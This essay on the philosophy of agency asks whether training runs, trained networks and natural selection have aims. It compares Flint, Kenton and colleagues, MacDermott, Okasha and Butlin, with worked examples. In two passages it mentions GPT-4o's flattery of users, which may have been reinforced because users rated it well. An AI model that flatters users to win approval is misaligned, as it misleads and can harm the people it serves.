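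The second result shows that any aim we read into the loop has to be low loss, not the positive square root the programmer wanted. The program missed that root but still reached zero loss, because the loss is zero at both roots and the formula favours neither.

The two runaway cases show the edges of the basin. With a step size of 0.05, estimates that start more than about 3.46 from zero grow without limit. With a step size of 0.001, that distance is about 22.4. Flint accepts that every basin has an edge, but in this case the edge depends on the step size, so it isn't a property of the loss alone.

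A start at 0 is a harder case for the view. The loss there is 4, higher than anywhere else between the two roots, but the gradient is zero, so the estimate never moves. Flint's code stops when the slope is flat, so it would give 0 as the square root of 2. This exception is fragile, since an estimate of 0.001 would move away from zero and end up at 1.414. A tendency can have exceptions, just as a pencil tends to fall but can balance on its tip. Still, this case shows more clearly that the update responds to the slope and not to how bad the result is.

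### The ball in a valley

The obvious objection is that this sense of aim is too broad. A ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, and if someone moves it on the way down, it still ends up there. Flint explicitly calls this an optimising system. If training has an aim only in the sense that the ball has one, it is hard to see why anyone would care.

The review under his essay makes a version of this argument. The reviewer says that if we worry about optimising systems as such, we have to include pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI. The reviewer thinks an agent must also learn, so that it can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

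It is hard to narrow the definition enough to exclude the ball. Tugby (2024) argues that there are reasons to state the "cybernetic" theory of goals in terms of what a system would do in other circumstances, but that it is difficult to do so without counterexamples, circularity or triviality. Triviality is a danger because a rock stays where it is unless something moves it, and if we can choose which disturbances count, nearly anything can meet the definition.

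Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the ball, since they allow purpose only in active behaviour, where the object is the source of the energy. The ball's energy comes from whoever lifted it and from gravity, while a torpedo carries its own fuel. They allow an active object to store energy from elsewhere, so a computer running on a battery would count as active too. But it would be strange if having an aim depended on the power supply.

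Flint replies that optimisation comes in degrees. Suppose we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, and then put a barrier in the ball's way. The ball alone would stop, but the robot could lift it over. The ball and the robot together can overcome more kinds of disturbance, so they are a stronger optimising system than the ball alone.

This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't put gradient descent very high on the scale. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* begins with a system that only moves downhill on an energy landscape and calls its behaviour ordinary and conventionally non-agential. The paper treats going around obstacles as a hallmark of intelligent behaviour, which can mean moving away from a goal now to get closer to it later. The square-root problem has a hump at zero between the two roots. If the programmer wants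 the positive root and the estimate is at −1.414, the loop will never climb the hump. The jump from 3 to −1.2 did cross it, but only because the step was too long. Training a network with billions of weights is a strong optimising system in one respect, since someone could disturb any of the weights and training might well recover, which is much more than a ball can do. It is fragile in other respects, and a small change to the code that computes the updates could stop the run altogether.

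### Who changes the target?

Flint also distinguishes the ball from the training run by retargetability. Someone generally has to reshape the valley to make the ball stop elsewhere, but can retarget the square-root program just by changing the 2 in the loss to a 3. From 1.414, with a step size of 0.05, the estimate then goes to 1.697, 1.738 and 1.731, and settles at the square root of 3, about 1.732.

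Being easy to retarget is more a property of the program than of the person who edits the loss. The program is easy to retarget whether or not anyone does it, just as a car can be easy to steer no matter who is at the wheel. Flint also counts the whole physical computer as the system, including the memory that holds the loss.

Being easy to retarget is poor evidence of having an aim. Suppose we put a light hinged gate on the ridge between two valleys, so that a touch decides which valley a ball rolls into. We can now retarget the ball with a tiny change, but the ball is no closer to having an aim of its own.

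If someone overwrites the estimate, later steps usually bring it back to a root, but if someone overwrites the 2, nothing in the program restores it. A developer who notices the mistake will type the 2 again, so the system that returns to the square root of 2 after either change is the computer together with the developer. This fits the tool view well, since the run does the correcting and people decide what it corrects towards. It also suggests that the run's aim, if it has one, comes from those people. It doesn't refute the minimal view, because people can lose their goals too, through a blow to the head for instance, and we don't conclude that they never had any.

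### Bottle caps and trained networks

Some definitions say that a system optimises for an outcome if the outcome is better than it would be without the system. Daniel Filan's counterexample is a bottle cap. Water is more likely to stay in the bottle with the cap on, but it would be absurd to say the cap is optimising for anything. A person whose liver failed would presumably stop earning money, but her liver isn't optimising her bank balance.

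Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that such definitions also exclude things they should include. For example, a second program might be ready to write in 1.414 if gradient descent fails to find it. Removing gradient descent would then not change the answer, even though gradient descent found it.

Under Flint's definition, a bottle of water with its cap on is not an optimising system. The water starts out inside the bottle, so it doesn't move from a larger set of configurations to a smaller one, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. He thinks the question about the liver has no answer, because we can call a person in an economy an optimising system without being able to say which of her organs does the optimising.

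A simple trained network is much like the bottle cap, in that something else shaped it to do a job and it does the job without correcting itself. If someone changes the line model's weight to 5 after training has ended, it stays at 5, whereas the training loop would have corrected it. Flint therefore says that a network that identifies faces is an AI system but not an optimising system. On the minimal view, the training run has an aim but the face recogniser it produces does not. This doesn't hold for every trained network, since one that steers a robot can be part of a system that corrects its course in the world.

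### Selection and control

Flint's definition treats a heat-seeking missile and a program searching for good weights as the same kind of thing. Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), thinks we should separate them. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again, and only its final choice matters. A controller, such as a missile or a thermostat, gets only one path. The missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, so every turn matters. A chess program is a controller that uses selection, because it has to play each game well but examines many possible moves before it makes one.

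Demski classes stochastic gradient descent as selection. Developers don't mind if a network is useless for millions of steps as long as it is good at the end. They would hesitate to run the same procedure on a live website, because it can make a network much worse for a while before making it better.

The classification fits a single step less well. Gradient descent doesn't compare two candidates and keep the better one, so a step is more like steering. Demski accounts for this by describing local search, which considers only small changes to the current option, as something like a controller inside a selection process. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* reworks his distinction into one between searching a model of the options and searching the options themselves. It describes searching a model as less like a thermostat and more like an agent. Gradient descent has no model of the loss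 beyond the slope at the current weights, so by this distinction too it is closer to a thermostat.

The feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues had in mind is a form of control, so the case for a minimal aim is strongest at the level of the single training step. But the missile can't undo the consequences of its mistakes, while a developer can save the weights, go back to an earlier copy, or rerun the training from a different start and keep the better network. Viewed across copies and runs, training is selection, and the person who keeps one network and deletes the others does part of the selecting. Demski wonders whether "selection" and "control" distinguish kinds of analysis more than kinds of object.

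## The view that the training process is an agent

According to Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not an agent, however reliably it gets back on course, because it would roll there whatever happened to it at the bottom. The researchers conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, while the trained policy in general is not. This is the strongest claim on the affirmative side, because it attributes agency to training but denies it to most of the networks that training produces.

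The idea behind the definition is that agents act for reasons. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve does, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

### How the test works

Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a series of experiments, which they illustrate with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). Because of ice, it has a 0.75 probability of ending up in the square it chose, and otherwise ends up in the opposite one (X is its final position). The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

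D, X and U are object-level variables, which describe what happens in a single trial. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on the others. The mechanism for X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can change X in one trial without changing its mechanism by lifting the mouse into the left square, or can change the mechanism by putting sand on the ice.

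The timing of a change also matters, because the mouse can respond only to a change made before it has settled on a policy. If the mouse runs many trials and can learn only from earlier ones, a change made before the policy is settled lasts through all the trials, while a change made afterwards affects one trial after the learning is over.

In the original setting, a mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Changing either mechanism reverses the best choice, and changing both restores it:

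| Chance of ending up where it chose | Chance the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and draws an arrow to any mechanism that responds. The result is a mechanised causal graph, which in this case has arrows from both the ice and the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. Most mechanisms don't respond to changes in other mechanisms this way. Moving the cheese, for example, doesn't change how slippery the ice is.

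To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenter then cuts links between the object-level variables. If the mouse gets cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up, it stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese (U) has no downstream links to cut, and the mouse keeps responding to where the cheese is. But if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops responding to the cheese as well, which shows that it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about. An arrow from one variable's mechanism to another's is called terminal if it survives when the first variable's outgoing links are cut but disappears when the second variable's are. The procedure labels the first variable a utility and the second a decision. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is its utility, and its position is neither.

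Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right graph under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose what is best for them and never switch between equally good rules.

### From the mouse to a training run

A thermostat with a rewired heater passes the test only if we count its designers as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues reason similarly about reinforcement learning. A trained policy normally changes its behaviour only if someone retrains it in a different environment, so the system that adapts is the policy together with its training. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

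The REINFORCE policy with one weight, θ, was rewarded for answer A. If the developer decides to reward answer B instead before training starts, the policy will almost always answer B after enough rounds. But if the developer switches the reward after training has ended, the policy keeps answering A.

This policy is a small example of a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues analyze a bandit algorithm and find that the choice is a decision and the reward is its utility.

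Strictly, though, plain REINFORCE fails part of the test. If both answers earn 1, there is no reason to prefer either, but producing A still raises θ by 0.5 and producing B lowers it by 0.5, so the policy drifts. If both earn 0, the policy doesn't change. The policy therefore responds to a change in the reward even when its answers don't affect the reward, which an agent in this sense shouldn't do. Practical methods subtract the average reward, which removes the drift in this example. Still, the result holds for an ideal learner, which real training only approximates.

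Under other definitions, the trained network can be the agent. The definition in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) is close to that of Kenton and colleagues. It requires a "policy generator", which works out courses of action from goals, observations and memory. A program with a fixed policy therefore doesn't count, but a model with fixed weights could still count if it adapts within a conversation. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a policy that maps a goal and the history so far to an action, which makes the trained network itself the agent.

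### One training system, two agents

Many reinforcement learning systems train an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as choosing the action with the highest predicted reward, so its utility is the critic's prediction for that action. The critic's utility is the negative of its squared error. For example, if the critic predicts 3 for going left and 5 for going right, the actor goes right. If the reward is then 1, the actor's utility is still 5, and the critic's is −(1 − 5)² = −16.

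If the effects of the actions change, so that going right leads somewhere else, the critic's predictions have to change too. If we hold those predictions fixed, the actor does not change its behavior, because its utility depends only on them. The procedure therefore finds two agents with different utilities, and the actor adapts to the world only through the critic.

A modeller can also leave the critic out and draw a single agent whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept this as an accurate, less detailed description of the same system. They reject a graph in which the critic is an agent but the actor is ordinary machinery. Standard analysis of that graph would imply that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, although in practice it plainly is. "The training process is an agent" therefore doesn't specify how many agents there are. The procedure can also miscount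 agents when a person and a robot share a utility, because it wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent.

### Changing the labels

Kenton and colleagues make their claim about reinforcement learning. One can infer from their definition that the claim also holds for supervised training, where the data contain the right answers, but they do not show this.

In the line-fitting loop, the model's output corresponds to the mouse's choice, and a low loss corresponds to the cheese. Changing the second data point from 4 to 6 changes how the outputs affect the loss, and the weight moves toward 2.8 instead of 2. If the developer replaces the loss with a constant, the outputs no longer affect it, so the gradient is zero and the weight doesn't change, whatever the constant is. The loop therefore passes the test, with the output as a decision and a low loss as its utility.

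This is a limited kind of agency, however. The mouse's choice affects where it ends up and therefore whether it eats, and the mouse adapts its choice to the ice. The line-fitting loop's outputs affect only the loss. The definition depends on how a system would behave if its actions influenced the world differently, and the only "world" here is a formula and some data that the developer supplied. When a robot learns to walk, its reward depends on what its actions do on a real floor. A language model rewarded for matching a stored answer is closer to the line-fitting loop, even though developers call this reinforcement learning.

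The result also depends on whether we treat the 4 as part of the mechanism of the loss, in which case the loop adapts, or as an ordinary input, in which case it doesn't. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. They describe a mouse example with the same causal structure but no variables marked as mechanisms, and the procedure finds no agent in it.

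### Predicting a system by its goal

An older approach is to ask whether ascribing a goal to a system helps us predict it. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use the laws of physics (the physical stance), use what the thing was designed to do (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance).

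Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a record of inputs and outputs. One treats the system as a device and describes it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs. The other treats it as an agent and describes it by the goal it pursues. If both explanations start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

probability of an agent = P(record if agent) / [P(record if agent) + P(record if device)]

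Rules and goals with shorter descriptions can get more weight at the start. Newton's laws do better for a falling stone, because someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, "heat if the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge" between the two descriptions. They also consider the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. They conclude that there can be a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward a purely reactive system. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, however, the same network with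 frozen weights would generally not be an agent.

The two approaches may also disagree about training itself, but in the opposite direction. Even for a network with billions of weights, the update rule is a short formula, and together with the data and the program's random choices it predicts every step exactly. The prediction that training will lower the loss is also short but much less detailed. An observer with unlimited computing power would therefore do better to treat training as a device. Describing training by its goal may be more useful to a person who can't compute the steps, and Orseau and colleagues suggest that their calculation could account for what the observer can compute.

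Kenton and colleagues object that this method has almost nothing to compress when a system makes only one choice between two options. They also object that, because the method relies only on a system's actual behavior, it may wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by degree. On their definition, a variable is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising that function predicts it well. For each level of success that a system could reach, they take the most random behaviour that reaches it. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts the system, and compare it with a blind guess:

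goal-directedness = average log-probability under the best goal-based prediction − average log-probability under a blind guess

Consider a mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, so the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess between two directions gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.)

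The harder a goal is to reach, the stronger the evidence a policy can give that it is pursuing that goal. When MacDermott and colleagues used a windy grid with a cliff along one side, the best policy scored 37.8 with a single square as the goal and 16.8 after they extended the goal to three squares.

We can also apply the measure to the tiny REINFORCE policy. Suppose a coin toss before each run decides whether A or B earns the reward, and we stop each run when the policy gives the rewarded answer 80% of the time. Training then scores 0.19, like the mouse. A frozen policy that always answers A scores 0.69 if we look only at cases in which A earns the reward. Across both results of the toss, it gives the rewarded answer half the time and scores 0. So the measure matches Kenton and colleagues' view of the frozen policy only if we vary which answer earns the reward. MacDermott and colleagues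 recognise this limitation and suggest that interventions might help to distinguish a system's true goals from ones that happen to fit its behaviour.

None of this gives an agreed definition of a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the intentional stance as increasingly useful for predicting AI agents, but treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to be done.

### Where to draw the boundary

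If including the designers makes a thermostat an agent, then almost any product with attentive makers is an agent too. A kettle together with its manufacturer would count, because the manufacturer would have built the kettle differently if water boiled at 80 degrees.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, the variables are a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. Removing the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing the reading instead makes the thermometer the utility.

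In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that this problem affects agency in general. They start from the premise that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts in pursuit of it. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a choice the observer must make. An observer can say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that as its goal. A fixed policy is adaptive if we count any change of output in response to input, but not if we count only changes to the policy itself.

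We find an agent if we draw the boundary around the whole run, but not if we draw it around the update rule alone, since the formula stays the same whatever the reward is. If we also include the developers, the reward is no longer the utility. It becomes a means, like the mouse's position, because the developers would rewrite it if it stopped serving their purposes. Kenton and colleagues note that when a graph omits a real utility, the procedure labels that utility's causes as utilities instead. A defender of the tool view can argue that the reward looks like the run's own end only because the graph leaves out the people whose ends it serves.

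However, the thermostat passes the test only if we count its designers as part of the system, while training passes without its developers. If the designers go home, the thermostat just keeps cooling the room. But if developers start a training run and go home, and the floor under their robot then becomes slippery, the updates will still push the policy towards a different way of walking.

Frame-dependence also doesn't make every answer equally good. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and we can measure either speed. Similarly, once we have chosen the variables, an experiment can show whether the policy responds to a changed reward. Abel and colleagues mention that predictive or explanatory power could be one basis for choosing a frame, although they think it is unclear which principles are defensible.

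A good reason to consider the training run separately from its developers is that the two respond to different consequences. If GPT-4o's flattery had done its users far more harm, but every score used in training had stayed the same, the run would have produced the same model. OpenAI's staff would presumably not have released it if they had known about the harm. Treating the run and the staff as a single agent would hide this difference.

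### How finely to describe the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and the modeller has already decided what counts as a goal and as an agent.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are about goals that behaviour can't affect. A mouse may be looking for cheese in a grid that has none, or it may end up in the same black hole whichever way it turns. In these cases random behaviour is as good as any other, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0 whenever every policy does equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so it can't show that the mouse doesn't want cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues already say that a lack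 of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean a lack of the goal, so these examples are only a limited objection to their measure.

The harder problem is how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Similarly, a training run that lowers the loss on its training texts usually lowers it on similar new texts too, so its behaviour fits both the goal of low loss on those texts and the goal of low loss on texts of that kind.

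We can settle this particular question by intervening. If we change the new texts but not the training texts, the run produces exactly the same weights, so it is directed at the training texts. (If the developers use the new texts to decide when to stop, the system that includes the developers does respond to the change.) But someone has to think of both descriptions before testing them, and there are always finer ones. To that extent, Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on the observer's concepts.

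Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside trained networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. It is easier to find a candidate goal in a training program, because its loss is a formula in the code, but we still have to decide whether that formula is the run's goal or just part of its arithmetic. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the idea that measures of goal-directedness remain useful as heuristics, if researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures in suitable settings.

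### How far this falls short of intention

Most accounts of intention require a represented end and a belief about how to bring it about, but a system can adapt to consequences without either. Kenton and colleagues say that the mouse must be "aware" of a change to adapt to it, but they mean this in a very weak sense. The mouse can become aware that the ice is slippery by slipping on it in trial after trial. A training run can become "aware" of a changed reward only in a similar sense, when the new reward starts to affect its updates.

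People can learn of a change in other ways, and Kenton and colleagues note that we can easily tell them about one. Someone who reads a sign about thin ice can walk around the ice without having fallen through it before. The update rule has no such foresight. Kenton and colleagues don't require foresight of an agent, and they describe another proposal, by Richard Ngo, which includes self-awareness and planning, as agency in a much stronger sense.

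## The view that aims belong to what training produces

On one view, training can give a network functions, or even goals, while having no goals of its own. Natural selection likewise produced animals that hunt, hide and look for mates, though it wanted nothing. Kenton and colleagues hold roughly the reverse, ascribing agency to the training process and denying it to most of the networks it produces.

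### Organisms as agents and evolution as an agent

Biologists often talk as if evolution were full of agents, saying that a plant is trying to attract bees or that nature chooses the best traits. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha separates two kinds of such talk. Type 1 agential thinking treats something that evolved, usually an organism, as an agent, while type 2 treats natural selection itself as one. Wilson's review of the book repeats Okasha's example of a cactus. In type 1 terms, the cactus has the goal of surviving, and its spines are its strategy against animals that would eat it.

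Okasha accepts a good deal of type 1 thinking. He thinks that biological facts can justify describing organisms as having goals, though he doesn't suppose that a cactus has thoughts. Organisms often behave in goal-directed ways, adjust to their surroundings, and have traits that evolved because they were useful. In a podcast interview, Carroll's *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, he gives the example of salmon that swim thousands of kilometres back to the stream where they hatched. Biologists seeing this for the first time would reasonably ask what the fish were trying to achieve. He contrasts such goals with an illegitimate kind of teleology, on which evolution is heading towards human beings or natural selection anticipates the future.

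His condition for type 1 thinking is unity of purpose, which means that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness, or roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. Some flowering plants fail this condition in one respect, because genes in their mitochondria stop them producing pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through the seed and not the pollen, so these genes can still be passed on when the plant makes no pollen. Male sterility therefore makes sense as a goal of the genes but not of the plant.

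Wilson objects that hardly any organism would pass a strict version of this test, since such conflicts are common. People have conflicting motives too, and we still call them agents. He suggests that unity of purpose comes in degrees. That seems right, but it means we can't use this condition to determine exactly where agency stops.

Okasha thinks biologists should give up type 2 thinking altogether. According to Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, the trouble is that calling natural selection an agent encourages people to think of it as a directed process that leads to ever-higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. The objection isn't that selection lacks beliefs and desires, since plenty of organisms lack them too.

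### Why selection need not maximise anything

A prisoner's dilemma shows how wrong that expectation can be. Suppose that the animals in a population meet in random pairs, and that each animal either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave as their parents did. If a share p of the population cooperates, then:

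offspring per cooperator = 3p

offspring per defector = 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

mean fitness = p × 3p + (1 − p)(1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p²

Defectors are ahead by 1 + p whatever p is, so their share grows in every generation. The mean falls as it grows.

| Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
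| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0 | none left | 1 | 1 |

A population of only cooperators would triple each generation. After a few defectors appear and spread, the population eventually only replaces itself. Selection favours the fitter type at every stage, but a type's fitness depends on which other types are present, and each new defector leaves the other defectors with fewer cooperators to exploit. Okasha discusses several well-known models in which selection does maximise fitness, and concludes that they rely on assumptions that don't always hold. He thinks biologists must find out from evidence how well adapted organisms are, because no general theorem guarantees that they will be well adapted.

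Selection maximises the share of defectors here only because of the payoffs. If a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 instead of 5, cooperators do better when they make up more than half of the population, and defectors do better when they are the majority. Selection then increases whichever type is in the majority, so it would be odd to say that it aims to increase either one.

Selection can also act at two levels at once. As Okasha explains to Carroll, a group of altruists may do better than a group of selfish individuals, while within each group the free riders do better than the altruists. Darwin recognized both effects in early human tribes. If selection were an agent, it would be working both for and against the altruists, which fits poorly with unity of purpose.

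### "Darwinian paranoia"

Peter Godfrey-Smith, also a philosopher of biology, distrusts agential thinking more widely. In a 2009 book he adopted the writer Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to explain all evolutionary outcomes by reasons, plots and strategies. Veit quotes him as saying that such explanations have an almost addictive appeal, and that people who have once seen an agenda behind a trait become reluctant to settle for a list of causes. He objects mainly to the picture of genes as little agents that compete to copy themselves.

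In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a discussion of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name, Dennett defended agential talk. He had expected many examples of biologists being led astray by thinking about agents, but he found none. He also noted that Godfrey-Smith himself writes of groups that "suppress" the activities of their members. Dennett doesn't object to mixing literal and metaphorical talk, because he doesn't believe there is a sharp line in nature between real agents and things we merely treat as agents. He judges such talk by whether it helps people make discoveries.

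Veit tries to supply the missing examples. In one, some mutants of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* produce a glue that holds them together in a mat on the surface of a broth, where they can get oxygen. Other cells, which biologists called cheats, live in the mat without producing glue, and when they multiply, the mat collapses. But the cheats can float away, and the researcher Paul Rainey and a colleague suggested that they could start new mats, as seeds start new plants. When a team tested the idea in 2014, groups of cells did better under a regime that made use of the cheats than under one that removed them. Veit thinks the word "cheat" had made this possibility hard to see, and the biologist Corina Tarnita recommends calling the cells non-producers.

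This is a fair answer to Dennett's challenge, but a few cases of a label delaying an idea don't show that agential talk does more harm than good overall. The example also concerns type 1 thinking, since the cheats are organisms. In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021), Veit agrees with Okasha that type 2 thinking is probably more harmful than useful, but notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

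People who study training run a similar risk. A network may have an odd habit because it lowered the loss, but the habit may also be left over from the random starting weights or be a side effect of something else that lowered the loss. Someone who asks only what aim training had in producing the habit will tend to overlook the last two explanations.

### From functions to goals

Millikan and others trace the heart's function to a history of natural selection. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies this account to learning, where we can also explain why something is there by pointing to what it does. Just as natural selection preserves traits in a population because of their effects on reproduction, learning preserves features of a single system, such as combinations of weights, because of their effects on the feedback the system receives.

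But something can persist because of its effects without having those effects as its function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, yet nobody thinks the leak is for poisoning people. The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore names particular processes that confer functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. His reason is that these processes build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes. Butlin follows him, and training a network is clearly a case of learning from feedback.

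On this account, but not on the tool view, GPT-4o's flattery could have a function that no one at OpenAI intended. If the flattery became stronger during training because users rated it well, its function was to win approval. Cactus spines have a function in the same sense, and training no more needs an aim to produce such functions than natural selection does.

Having a function isn't enough to have a goal. A heart has a function, but it isn't an agent. Fred Dretske, a philosopher of mind, held that agency requires behaviour governed by thought, and he set three conditions for it. The system must have an internal state correlated with some feature of its surroundings, it must learn to produce a certain behaviour when in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. A bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system is in the state that red pellets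 cause. A thermostat also has a state that tracks the temperature, but its designers connected that state to the heater, so it didn't learn the response. Dennett asked why learning should count for more than evolution or design. Butlin agrees that Dretske's position needs further defence on this point, but accepts the position for the sake of argument.

Butlin's complaint is different and concerns AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, a program showed it labelled pictures and used gradient descent to make the right label more likely. Certain patterns of activity inside the network came to correlate with pandas, and because of that correlation, the network learned to answer "panda" when those patterns occurred. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but Butlin thinks it pursues no goal and that it would be strange to call it an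 agent.

### AlexNet and the Atari player

To exclude AlexNet, Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. It has to use information about how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and to promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction. His main example of a system that meets this condition is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games in 2015. DQN receives the pixels on the screen, outputs joystick moves, and gets changes in the score as its reward.

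AlexNet's feedback gives it the right answer for each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN never gets the right move. Its moves do change what appears on the screen, and a move that earns no points may be the only way to reach a part of the game where there are many. DQN copes with this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it makes move a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After each move it corrects the estimate by the temporal-difference error:

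R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the move just brought, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the move that currently looks best there, and γ is the discount factor.

For example, a game might have two rooms. In the first, the player can take a coin, which is worth 2 points and ends the game, or open a door, which is worth nothing. Behind the door is a chest worth 10 points, and opening it also ends the game. If γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and each correction adds the whole error, then the first time the system opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the estimate for the door stays at 0. The system then opens the chest, the error is 10, and the estimate for the chest rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for the door is now 9, higher than the coin's value of 2, although opening the door has never earned a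 point.

The system has learned to open the door because of what comes afterwards, which Butlin takes to be the distinguishing feature of a goal. We can both explain and judge the move by its contribution to a higher score over the whole game. On his account, supervised learning gives a network functions, while reinforcement learning can also give it goals.

Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues in two ways. They find an agent in a bandit problem, but he says systems for solving such problems are generally not agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. Unlike them, he counts a policy with frozen weights as an agent, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning. He considers basing agency on the capacity to learn instead, which would bring him closer to them, and finds the idea somewhat attractive. He rejects it because he thinks a theory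 of agents should start from what makes an output an action, which in his view is how the output came about.

His emphasis on history has the strange consequence that two networks can play identically even though only one is an agent. If someone records DQN's moves and trains a second network to copy them by supervised learning, Butlin counts only DQN as an agent. The instrumental value of opening the door explains why the move is in the training data, but that value played no part in the second network's own learning, which only compared each output with the recorded move. This difference helps explain how the second network came to play this way, but it doesn't help predict what the network will do next. For prediction, someone could reasonably treat both networks as wanting a high score.

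### What this implies for a language model

During pre-training, the program always moves on to the token that actually came next in the text, so a language model's outputs never affect its inputs. Butlin concludes that models trained only in this way are not agents. This feature of training is easy to miss because, when people use the model, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. A pre-trained model might write a letter in which the first paragraph prepares the reader for a request in the last. But the letter is like the copied Atari moves, because the people who wrote the training texts arranged their paragraphs for a purpose and the model learned the arrangement.

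Reinforcement learning changes this, because the model now trains on its own answers, in which each token affects what it sees next. Butlin's account doesn't require a temporal-difference error, since he also accepts Monte Carlo control, a simpler method that averages the total reward that followed each choice. A policy gradient is similar, because a reward for the whole answer makes an early token more likely partly because of what that token led to. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 with reinforcement learning, but he doesn't classify it. His conditions suggest that such a model can acquire goals at this stage, although which goals is a further question.

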